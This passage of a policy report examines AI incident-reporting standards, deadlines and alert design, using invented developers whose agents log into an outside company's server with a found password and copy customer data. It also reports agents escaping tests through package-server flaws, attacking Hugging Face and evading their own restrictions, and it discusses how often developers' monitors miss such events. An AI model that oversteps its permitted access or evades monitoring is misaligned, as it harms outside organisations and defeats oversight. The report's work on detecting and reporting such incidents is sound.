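A standard could connect logging and reporting by requiring each message to cite the relevant log entries, for instance by trace identifier, and the developer to preserve those entries. An authority that needed more detail could then ask for it. Northgate would provide commands and readable reasoning, and Eastmoor would provide a network log and perhaps a recording of the screen.

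## Would the same report mean the same thing from different developers?

If every message cites the log entries behind it, an authority can examine a single event closely. It will also want to compare reports, for example to see whether one company's agents escape more often than another's. A shared file format isn't enough for this, because two developers can describe the same event differently on the same form. A developer with good monitoring will also send more reports than one with poor monitoring, even if their agents behave equally badly.

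### From the OECD's list to an international standard

Most work on a common form starts from the OECD's list of 29 criteria. Perset and colleagues chose them from the 88 criteria in four existing schemes: a framework for classifying AI systems, a public database of AI incidents, a product recall portal and the OECD's own media monitor. They included ten because at least three of the schemes used them, and the other 19 because they added important information, such as who was submitting the report.

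The seven mandatory criteria are the title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the product and the developer's name are optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone can use, since a member of the public may not know which model a company was running.

The OECD recommends menus and yes/no answers for many criteria because they make reports easier to compare. It also accepts that its flexible approach will lead to variations in reporting, and suggests that policymakers study these to learn how different countries perceive incidents. The variations would interest a researcher, but an authority trying to count escapes would prefer consistent reports.

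In spring 2025 the OECD asked the international committee for AI standards to turn its list of reporting elements into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870. Under the original proposal, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, countries would be able to compare and exchange data while each decided how to implement reporting. Garris, the project's editor, reports in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the list had grown to 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and other matters. The standard was still a working draft when he presented it, with three more drafts due before publication, which was targeted for October 2027.

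The draft specifies what an incident report should contain, but not which events require one, who must send it or who should receive it. Of the six parts of a channel, it supplies a data model and some vocabulary.

The draft and the OECD define an AI incident differently. Garris defines it as an event that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses. The OECD calls an event an incident only if harm followed. If a country switched from the OECD's definition to the draft's, its incident count would rise even if agents behaved the same.

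### ETSI's directory and common record

ETSI published its own version, the AI Common Incident Expression, in March 2026. It has two layers. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) defines a directory of reporting resources, such as incident databases, technical specifications and other directories. Each entry must include the format version and the resource's type, name, address and contact details. Anyone can run their own copy of the directory, which helps people find incident reports but doesn't contain any.

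The reports use the common record in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026). It has 30 fields, and the eight required ones are the OECD's seven plus a version number. The document's main text allows free text in 25 of the 30 fields, including seven of the required ones.

Suppose Northgate and Eastmoor, the two invented developers, both report the break-in at Harrow Freight. They might fill in the required fields as follows.

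| Required field | Northgate | Eastmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0.1 | 1.0.1 |
| Title | Unauthorised entry to a company's server | Unexpected connection during a test |
| Description | Agent logged in with a found password and copied customer addresses | Agent connected to an outside address |
| System's relation to the incident | Direct cause | Human error |
| Submitter | Developer | Developer |
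| Supporting material | Link to a summary | Link to a network log |
| Severity | Incident | Hazard |
| Harm type | Economic/property | Reputational |

Both answers are defensible. Eastmoor's log records the connection but not the copied file, so the company doesn't know of any harm, and somebody did misconfigure the proxy. But Eastmoor gets the milder label because it keeps poorer records, so an authority counting incidents would count one for Northgate and none for Eastmoor.

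Guidance could reduce some of these differences. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have the documentation and system access needed to diagnose a problem, and that regulators can make them all analyse causes to the same standard. It presents this as an advantage of mandatory reporting over public databases, which rely on whatever people publish or volunteer. For instance, a regulator could decide whether a badly configured proxy counts as the cause when an agent chose to go through it.

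The record also lacks some facts that an authority would want to compare. It has no field for when the developer detected the event or told the affected party, so nobody could calculate how long either took. It has menus for the type of harm, the system's tasks and its level of autonomy, but none for what the system did, so an action such as logging in without permission could be recorded only in free text.

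Some of the problems look like drafting mistakes. The OECD's severity scale consists of hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. ETSI's menu lists "incident" twice and omits "disaster", although ETSI defines an AI disaster in Part 1. The menu also lets the sender select more than one level for an event.

A worse mistake affects the required field for supporting material. The main text asks for a link to the evidence, but the machine-readable version describes the field as the organisations that developed or deployed the system. A programmer working from that version might reasonably enter "Northgate" instead of a link. The machine-readable version as printed also isn't valid JSON, the data format it uses, because it has missing commas and values. Standard checking software would reject it before checking any report.

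ETSI can easily correct these errors in a new edition. Until then, developers who adopt the format will have to correct the errors themselves, and they may do so differently.

### Is flexibility the same as neutrality?

ETSI describes its framework as "connective tissue for sharing". While preparing it, ETSI identified three groups of users: outside organisations that collect incident reports, governments that run their own repositories, and companies that deal with vulnerabilities in their products. These groups would struggle to agree on a long form. A charity that catalogues harms from news stories can't supply a model's version number, so a form that required one would exclude it. With a minimal record, each group can share what it has.

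This is a good defence of the directory, which only has to help people find things, and of a form for the public. It works less well for developers, who know their own names, their products and usually the date. A system of any design could fill in those fields truthfully, so making them optional for developers makes reports harder to compare without making the standard more neutral between designs.

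Free text does sometimes help keep a standard neutral. ETSI's menu of tasks includes forecasting and chatbots, but nothing that clearly describes an agent repairing software or operating a computer, so the developer of such an agent needs to be able to write in another answer. This option is less necessary in a menu of outside effects, like the "actions" in Northgate's message.

One solution would be to keep the common record for everyone and add a stricter profile for developers. The profile would use the same fields but make more of them mandatory, define their values and distinguish "not known" from "not applicable". The OECD already lets other reporting systems make additional criteria mandatory. Software could still combine the parts that a charity's report and a developer's have in common, but an authority comparing developers would use only reports that met the stricter rules.

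### Safety, security and the agent itself

ETSI also found that people need to know fundamentally different things for "AI safety" and "AI security". The third part of its series is due to be a separate record for security. ETSI's sample directory lists only the first two parts, which suggests that the third wasn't ready in March.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* defines safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A security report therefore needs more information about the attacker. The Northgate event is hard to classify this way because nobody attacked Northgate's agent. To Northgate it was a safety failure, but to Harrow Freight it was an ordinary security incident in which the agent was the attacker. A report that served both companies would need both safety and security information.

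*Beyond Predictable Paths* concentrates on agents that somebody has attacked, and argues that existing forms don't describe them well. An ordinary AI system may fail in a single exchange, with one input and one bad output. An agent's failure can develop over many steps as it reads data, chooses tools and passes work to other agents. Drawing on 23 experts, the paper proposes 17 elements to document:

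- six on the agent and its path to the incident, including its messages, its reasoning, the data it read and changed, and its autonomy
- seven on its capabilities, including its tools, its permissions and who delegated the task
- four on how several agents worked together

Several of these elements come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. For example, a report would list the tools available to the agent and the tools it used. It would also give the autonomy the agent had by design and the autonomy it exercised, since an agent that publishes private data after a person presses "approve" is different from one that does so unsupervised. A similar pair would suit Northgate, whose agent had permission to reach a short list of addresses and reached others. An authority could compare such pairs across companies without knowing much about their systems.

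Other elements would be hard to compare. The paper covers only agents based on language models, and it calls for all the text they produce while reasoning. Eastmoor's agent produces none. Its record consists of clicks and key presses, which creates a problem the paper describes as the "semantic gap". A log may show that an agent clicked on a particular region of a web page, but not the useful fact that it pressed the "approve" button. Eastmoor would have to translate its clicks into meaningful actions before anyone could compare them with Northgate's commands.

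The 17 elements are probably more useful as a list of records to preserve than as fields in an urgent message. *Beyond Predictable Paths* separates the evidence a company should log from what it should disclose, and leaves open which information should be mandatory. It describes its scheme as preliminary and based on expert judgement, and doesn't report a trial on real incidents.

The paper also recommends categories instead of narrative text, mainly for privacy. Each category has to be broad enough to contain several reports, because a rare combination can identify the company involved. It also has to be narrow enough to separate incidents that differ in important ways. This will be difficult while there are few reports. In 2026, a category for agents that entered a national health insurer's server might have contained only the Medicare case.

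### One form for many recipients

Organisations could instead keep their own forms and let software translate between them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, including optional ones. One of OpenAI's forms had four required fields, while the form used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had 18 to 20. The systems also classified flaws and harms in incompatible ways, so a researcher who found a flaw affecting several companies had to describe it again for each one.

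FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form. It begins with three yes/no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30. The person reporting then gets a machine-readable file and can choose who should receive it.

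The form is mainly for flaws that outsiders find, such as a prompt that makes several companies' models misbehave, not for urgent alerts from a developer to a victim. But a developer with reporting duties in several countries could similarly fill in one detailed record and have software produce each authority's version.

But translation can't supply facts that nobody recorded. AI companies told the FLARE-AI team that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Of these, most existing forms had a specific field only for the model's name. If one authority requires the time of detection and another never asked for it, software can't convert the second authority's reports into the first's format.

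The evidence for FLARE-AI is still limited. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and asked security researchers to use prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers noticed ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team then fixed. This feedback probably made the form easier to use, but the team left it to future research to measure whether the form produces more reports or helps recipients deal with them faster.

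FLARE-AI was also still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), it could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

### A shared dictionary in medicine

Medicine has both a common report format and a common vocabulary. Drug companies and regulators exchange reports of suspected side effects in E2B, a format from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the industry agree on technical rules. E2B defines the fields, and a separate medical dictionary, MedDRA, supplies standard terms for the symptoms.

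For example, a patient might report "feeling queasy" while a doctor writes "nausea". The E2B message can keep the original words, and it adds a MedDRA code and the dictionary version. Both phrases map to the same preferred term, nausea, which belongs to a series of broader groups, the broadest being gastrointestinal disorders. A regulator can therefore count cases of nausea or look at stomach and bowel problems in general.

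A dictionary for AI events could treat the login at Harrow Freight the same way. This version is invented:

| Level | Northgate | Eastmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's own words | "Shell command used a password from a public repository" | "Agent typed a password into a login page" |
| Preferred term | Unauthorised login to an outside system | Unauthorised login to an outside system |
| Broader group | Action beyond permitted limits | Action beyond permitted limits |

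The companies' own words preserve the differences between their systems, and the preferred term lets an authority count the two events together. The term applies whether or not anyone was harmed, so Eastmoor could use it before finding out about the copied file. Neither the OECD's list nor ETSI's record has a field for such a code.

Building the dictionary would be harder for AI than it was for medicine. Doctors had names for most symptoms long before MedDRA existed, and the human body doesn't change with each new drug. New AI systems may do things that nobody has named. The dictionary would need regular updates, and it would need examples of borderline cases because even trained people can code the same event differently.

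Even with a good dictionary, report counts wouldn't measure risk. Drug regulators can't tell how common a side effect is from reports alone, because many cases go unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the drug. Reports of AI safety events also miss many cases and don't show how much each system was used.

### Why the weaker detector looks safer

Suppose Northgate's agents and Eastmoor's agents each cause 100 safety events in a year. Northgate has improved its monitoring since the Harrow Freight case and detects 90 of them. Eastmoor still relies on an employee reading a network log and detects 30. Both companies report everything they detect, using the same form and dictionary.

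Northgate's agents now look three times as dangerous as Eastmoor's. A newspaper might print the two totals side by side, and Northgate might lose a customer to Eastmoor for having found out what its agents were doing.

Differences in judgement can widen the gap. If Northgate's staff decide that two-thirds of the events they detect are reportable, they will send 60 reports. If Eastmoor's staff decide that only a third are, they will send ten, and Northgate will look six times as dangerous. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), events pass through a series of such filters, starting with detection, before they reach a public incident database, and the filters' biases multiply.

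American car-crash data has this problem even though companies all use the same form. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one that relies on conventional sources, because it learns of more. NHTSA also doesn't adjust the counts for the number of vehicles or the distance they travel, because companies don't have to report either.

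According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), Ford, for example, learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its driver-assistance system two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later from federal investigators. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that collection to transmit information about crashes.

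Consumer Reports suggests that any manufacturer able to receive data from its vehicles or monitor their performance should have a duty to identify and report incidents. A similar rule for AI would require developers to search the logs they already have, but it would also need a minimum logging standard.

A common form didn't prevent other problems in the crash data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) tried to use the data to compare highly automated vehicles with human drivers. Its study excluded 25% of the unique records it investigated because the event wasn't on a public road, a person was driving or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than the crashes people normally report to the police. That left about one record in six. "Minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes something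 more like a broken rear windscreen.

IIHS also found many duplicate records, often with conflicting information. AI reports will need a rule for what counts as one event. The malicious package from Anthropic's tests, which ran on 15 systems, could reasonably be counted as one event or 15. *The Agent Incident Registry* records each coordinated campaign once, however many victims it has, and warns readers not to assume that equal numbers of records mean equal numbers of people affected.

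There is already some evidence of gaps in AI developers' detection. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. A monitor that checked a random fifth of an agent's activity would find only about 20 events in 100, even if it recognised every event in that fifth. *Deviant Machines* also reports that Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of the four that the company eventually found. The scan therefore caught at most 75% of the incidents, since there may be others that nobody has found.

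*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, found the same bias in its attempt to build an index of incidents. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations. Their methods and criteria may also change over time, so a rising count from one company might reflect a better detector instead of worse behaviour.

### What should accompany a count?

An authority could correct the comparison between Northgate and Eastmoor if it knew what fraction of events each company's monitoring detects and how many agent runs each company carried out. It would divide the number of reports by the detection rate to estimate the number of events, then divide that by the number of runs to estimate the rate of events. Suppose Northgate carried out a million agent runs in the year and Eastmoor 200,000.

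| | Northgate | Eastmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 90 | 30 |
| Tested detection rate | 90% | 30% |
| Estimated events | 100 | 100 |
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 runs | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Estimated events per 10,000 runs | 1 | 5 |

After both corrections, Eastmoor's agents cause five times as many events per run as Northgate's, although the raw counts make Northgate look three times as dangerous. Adjusting for use alone would have shown that Eastmoor's rate was higher but greatly understated the difference.

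Asking for the volume of use doesn't prescribe an implementation, but someone has to choose the unit. A run may last ten seconds or three days, and a count of tool calls would make no sense for Eastmoor. It might be best to ask for both the number of runs and the hours of operation, since either company can record both.

The type of work matters too. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system has more opportunities to produce reportable events in more complex environments. For example, an agent whose developer has told it to break into software has far more chances to enter the wrong server than one that answers questions about train times. IIHS wants car companies to report their monthly mileage by location, and AI developers could similarly give separate totals for security tests, other internal work and customers' use.

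It would also help to know how the developer found each event. NHTSA's crash data already shows where companies got their information. When NHTSA first released the data, the most common source was telematics, the data that vehicles send back to their makers. The second most common was consumer complaints for driver assistance and field reports for automated driving. An AI standard could include a similar field, with options for automatic monitoring, a member of staff, the affected party, or someone else. A developer that learns of most events from the affected parties probably has poor monitoring. To fill in this field, developers wouldn't have to name their detector or use a particular one.

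The tested detection rate would be the most useful figure and the hardest to obtain. Testers could measure it by planting events, but with only a few tests the result would be very uncertain. If Eastmoor detected six of 20 planted events, its measured rate would be 30%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 54%. Its 30 reports could represent from about 55 to 250 real events. If it detected 60 of 200 planted events, the range would narrow to roughly 80 to 130 real events. Both estimates assume that the planted events are as hard to notice as real ones.

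The test could favour one kind of system. If every planted event were a suspicious shell command, Northgate could take the test and Eastmoor couldn't. Testers could avoid this by defining events by their outside effects. For instance, they might set up a server that stands in for another company's, have each developer's agent log in to it without permission, and record whether the developer notices and how long that takes. Both companies could take that test with their existing monitoring.

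If the standard required developers only to publish the result, they could still choose any detector, even a bad one. A minimum score, such as detecting 80% of planted events, would be a performance-based rule for monitoring, and Eastmoor might have to replace its employee with software to meet it. The testers would also need to keep changing the events so that developers couldn't tune their monitoring to them.

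None of these figures needs to be in an urgent alert. Harrow Freight doesn't need to know how many runs Northgate completed last year, and waiting for the figure would delay the message. Developers could send the volume of use and test results to the authority in a separate statement every few months, and include only the source of detection in each report. An authority that published counts could print the volume of use and the tested detection rate beside them, so that a newspaper comparing Northgate with Eastmoor would at least have the figures it needs.

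## How fast must AI events be reported, and would a live channel help?

An urgent alert can leave those figures out, but the main AI reporting rules rarely require one. Most of their deadlines allow two to 15 days to notify a public authority. None of the rules compared below requires a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its agent has entered, although minutes are most likely to matter for that message.

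### What the rules require

Two of the four sets of rules are European. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, and its current text is in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires these models' providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code specifies how. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains when those deadlines start to run.

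The other two are American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
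| To whom | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
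| Clock starts | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware of the incident | Signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | Developer discovers the incident | Developer learns of the incident or reasonably believes it happened |
| Near misses | No | Not on their own | Only if a model deceives its developer in certain ways | Largely as in California |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 in practice | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

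Article 73 has two sets of dates because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The postponed part includes the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so few if any systems are subject to the reporting duty yet. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, therefore treats the high-risk duties as not yet live.

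The later dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The amendments also changed who receives some reports. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the company generally reports to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the national authority of the country where the company or its representative is based.

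### Where the thresholds fall

The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission's draft guidance sets a high bar for some of these. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. Signs of irreversible disruption include having to rebuild physical infrastructure. The Act required this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September, and no final version appears to have followed.

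The American threshold is also high. In California, an event generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury or harm the law calls catastrophic. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's closely, but kept a shorter deadline.

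Suppose Northgate has signed the code and is large enough to come under both American laws. The break-in at Harrow Freight would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, so Northgate would have five days to report it from 11:05, when its engineer confirmed what the agent had done. It wouldn't have to report the break-in in California, because nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive Northgate. Californian officials took a similar view of the Hugging Face attack. New York would probably reach the same result, and Article 73 wouldn't cover a software-repair agent under test. Northgate's notification at 16:00 would therefore come more than four days before its only legal deadline.

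One episode may not have met even the European threshold for reporting. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes an investigation which found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a message board, making 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July 2026. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit flaws in the site. Of the Act's four outcomes, Hennis finds only harm to property arguable, since the wiki was dormant. The Commission nevertheless confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, though it declined to say when. Companies can apparently report an event without first establishing that they are legally required to.

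Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A faster channel to EU regulators wouldn't solve this problem, because it concerns which incidents must be reported.

### A form and a duty officer

The shortest deadline in the table is 24 hours. A developer can meet it with a web form, a telephone number and someone on duty who is allowed to use them. A permanent data connection would cut transmission time from perhaps a minute to less than a second, but nearly all the delay comes before the message is sent. Northgate's notification reached the authority 13 hours and 44 minutes after the login, and almost all of that time went on noticing the event, confirming it and deciding what to report.

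The AI Act allows staged reporting, which makes short deadlines easier to meet. Under the code, a signatory updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then files a final report within 60 days. The first report can be brief because the AI Office can ask for more. The office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

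Article 73 also gives providers a practical reason to report early. A provider must investigate a serious incident without delay, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. If its engineers want to test a changed version of the system the same day, the provider must report before they start.

The start of a reporting period can cause more trouble than its length. Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (an organisation that uses the system) becomes aware. Suppose a hospital notices that an AI system has harmed a patient but takes 14 days to tell the provider. The provider then has one day left to report if the period began when the hospital noticed, or 15 days if it began when the provider was told. A common standard could avoid this ambiguity by requiring both dates and stating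 which one starts the period.

A reporting standard also needs a rule for weekends. Under the EU's general 1971 law on time limits, a period of two days or more must include at least two working days, so a two-day limit that starts on a Friday evening would probably run until the end of Tuesday. That is tolerable for oversight, but a standard for emergencies would have to state that its hours run through weekends and holidays. Both sender and recipient would then need duty officers, since a message sent at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is no use if nobody reads it until Monday.

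### When minutes matter

Reporting within minutes matters most while an attack is under way. A warning in the first hour of the July attack could have let Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out before they spread across its clusters. The developer and the victim both need the warning immediately, because each can act only on its own systems.

A second case is the theft of a model. A model's learned parameters might take up a terabyte, which would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The code allows five days to report such a theft, by which time the thief could have made many copies.

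Only an automatic alarm inside the company is likely to interrupt a transfer that short. Under the code, signatories already control access to every device that stores unreleased parameters, with alerts if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Once the files have left, an outside alert helps only if someone can still act on it. For instance, the cloud company whose machines received the copy might be able to freeze the account.

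The third case is a weakness that several developers may share, such as the package-server flaws that let OpenAI's agents out in July. If agents or criminals are already exploiting such a flaw, the software's maker needs to know so it can write a fix, and other developers so they can disconnect the server until the fix arrives. Reporting within hours is often fast enough, because writing and installing a fix takes time anyway.

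In all three cases the people who can act quickly mostly work for companies. A public authority can help by passing a warning to many organisations at once, particularly if the developer doesn't know who is affected. But sending an alert only to the authority would add a step before it reached the people who could use it.

### Ten real alarms among ten thousand

If minutes matter, a detector could send alerts automatically. But because dangerous events are rare, even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms.

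Suppose that a developer handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its detector catches 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. The daily result is as follows:

- real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 = about 10,000
- share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ 10,009.9 = about 0.1%

A recipient would have to read about a thousand alerts to find a real one. eCall has far fewer false alarms per real one, though they make up about 85% of its calls. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one harmless session in a thousand to about one in a million. Improving the catch rate from 99% to 100% would add only one real alarm every ten days.

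The developer could raise the score at which the detector sends an alert. If the stricter setting caught 80% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flagged 0.001% of harmless ones, it would produce eight real alarms and 100 false ones a day. The workload would fall by 99%, but the detector would miss two dangerous sessions every day instead of one every ten days.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a first reviewer spends an average of one minute on each alert, discards 98% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones. That leaves about 200 false alarms and 9.4 real alerts. A second reviewer spends ten minutes on each of these, discards 99% of the remaining false alarms and again keeps 95% of the real alerts. About 11 alerts a day remain, of which about nine are real.

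Part of the delay comes from the checks and part from waiting for a free reviewer. About seven alerts would arrive each minute. With seven first reviewers on duty, the average wait would be about 20 minutes by a standard queueing formula, because the team would have almost no spare capacity. An eighth reviewer would cut the wait to about 35 seconds. With eight first reviewers and three second reviewers, a dangerous session would get through both checks in about 13 minutes on average.

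That takes 11 people on duty at all hours, or 33 eight-hour shifts a day. A large developer could afford this. But the calculation assumes that alerts arrive at random, and an agent that attacks hundreds of servers at once could fill the queue in seconds. If the developer employed reviewers only during office hours, an alert at six in the evening would wait until nine the next morning.

Reviewers may also keep fewer than the assumed 95% of real alarms. Each of the eight first reviewers would see about 420 alerts in a shift, but a real one only every two or three shifts. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking closely. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop a run after the alert of 27 June, though they were responding to a single alert rather than the last of several hundred. Reviewers can also judge only what the records show. Northgate's engineer needed 95 minutes to confirm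 that the server belonged to an outside company.

The problem nearly disappears where dangerous events are common. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 tests in which it asks agents to break into software, and agents leave the test environment in ten of them. The original detector would raise, on average, 9.9 real alarms and about one false one.

| Where the detector runs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
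|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million ordinary sessions | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| The same sessions, stricter setting | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| The same sessions, original setting and two human checks | 8.9 | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000 hazardous tests, original setting | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |

Automatic alerts to outsiders could therefore work for hazardous tests, even though they would be useless for ordinary traffic. This is encouraging because the four 2026 incidents examined earlier all came from internal tests. During a test, a developer can often do even better by checking each connection against a list of permitted addresses instead of relying on a score.

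### Three designs

A common channel could carry everything as it happens, only the alerts a detector raises, or only the alerts a person has confirmed. The table compares the three for the developer with 10 million sessions a day, assuming 20 records per session.

| | Continuous stream | Automatic alerts | Human-confirmed alerts, then fuller reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent per day | 200 million records | About 10,000 alerts | About 11 alerts |
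| Delay after detection | Not applicable, since the recipient must do the detecting | Seconds | About 13 minutes with round-the-clock staff, hours without |
| Who sorts real from false | Recipient | Recipient | Developer |
| What must be common | The records | The trigger and the alert | The trigger and the alert |
| How a real event gets lost | Recipient's detector misses it | Recipient overlooks it among false alarms | Developer's staff dismiss it |

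The one real advantage of a continuous stream is that the developer can't choose to withhold an event. But the recipient would need its own detectors, staff to run them, and a way to understand the records. A detector built to read Northgate's commands couldn't interpret Eastmoor's clicks and key presses. For a single detector to work for both companies, the standard would have to dictate how their agents record what they do, and perhaps how they act. This makes a continuous stream the hardest of the three designs to specify without prescribing an implementation.

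The nuclear system requires a live stream only during a declared emergency, and only of a few dozen chosen readings. An AI authority could similarly ask a developer for frequent updates in a declared emergency on, for example, how many agents were still running and which outside systems they had reached. This stream would have about five fields and last a day or two.

Automatic alerts are fast, but a standard can require them without prescribing how they are built only if the trigger is an outside effect instead of a detector's score. For example, the standard could require an immediate alert whenever a hazardous test connects to a system that isn't on its permitted list. Northgate and Eastmoor could both comply using whatever software they liked.

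Human-confirmed alerts suit most other events. The recipient gets few enough messages to take each one seriously, and the developer can later add what it learns. But the channel depends on the judgement of the developer's staff, who may be asleep, overworked or reluctant to report their own company.

A time limit on the check would reduce that weakness. If nobody had confirmed or dismissed a serious alert within an hour, the developer's software would send it anyway, marked "unconfirmed". This would work only for a small class of alerts, such as those for an agent entering an outside system, because the general detector raises seven a minute. Northgate's software flagged the connection at 09:30, so Harrow Freight would have received an unconfirmed alert at 10:30 instead of a confirmed one at 12:10. The extra hour and 40 minutes would have been useful, but checking the logs during the night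 would have helped much more.

The most defensible arrangement keeps full records inside the company, where its own detectors can use them within seconds. Automatic alerts go directly to the affected organisation in the few situations where most alarms are real. A person checks all other alarms first, and the authority receives confirmed alerts, followed by fuller reports. Only the alerts and reports need a common format.

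### Could one message satisfy several authorities?

A company may owe reports to several authorities during an emergency. DLA Piper gives the example of operators that use AI in energy grids, transport networks or hospitals. In the EU, such an operator might have to notify a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, a cybersecurity authority under the NIS 2 Directive and a national coordinator under a directive on the resilience of critical services. If the event exposed personal data, the operator would usually also have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours.

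The laws differ in what triggers a report as well as in who receives it. The AI Act requires one when AI may have caused the failure, while the two directives apply when an essential service fails, whatever the cause. An electricity company might therefore have to send the cybersecurity authority an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a blackout, before anybody suspects the AI system that balances the grid. A shared message would need a field for AI involvement that could start as "not known" and change to "suspected" in an update.

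The AI Act deals with some of this overlap by dropping reports instead of merging them. If a provider of certain high-risk systems already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to medical devices. This saves paperwork, but an AI authority that wanted to know how often AI systems injured patients would have to get the figures from the medical regulators.

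Finance offers a precedent for a common reporting format. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, or FIRE. It is a common set of fields for banks and other financial firms to report operational failures and cyberattacks. Each authority can adopt all, part or none of it, and still sets its own reporting triggers and deadlines. A bank that operates in ten countries could fill in mostly the same fields for all ten, even if one regulator wanted the report within hours and another within days.

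FIRE shows that authorities can agree on the fields in a report without first agreeing on when a firm must file one. Agreeing on fields is the easier half of the problem, and probably the only half that AI regulators could settle soon, because the EU and California thresholds are so far apart. But a common format doesn't tell a firm which authorities it must report to. And because authorities are free to adopt just part of FIRE, some of the variation that a common format is meant to remove comes back.

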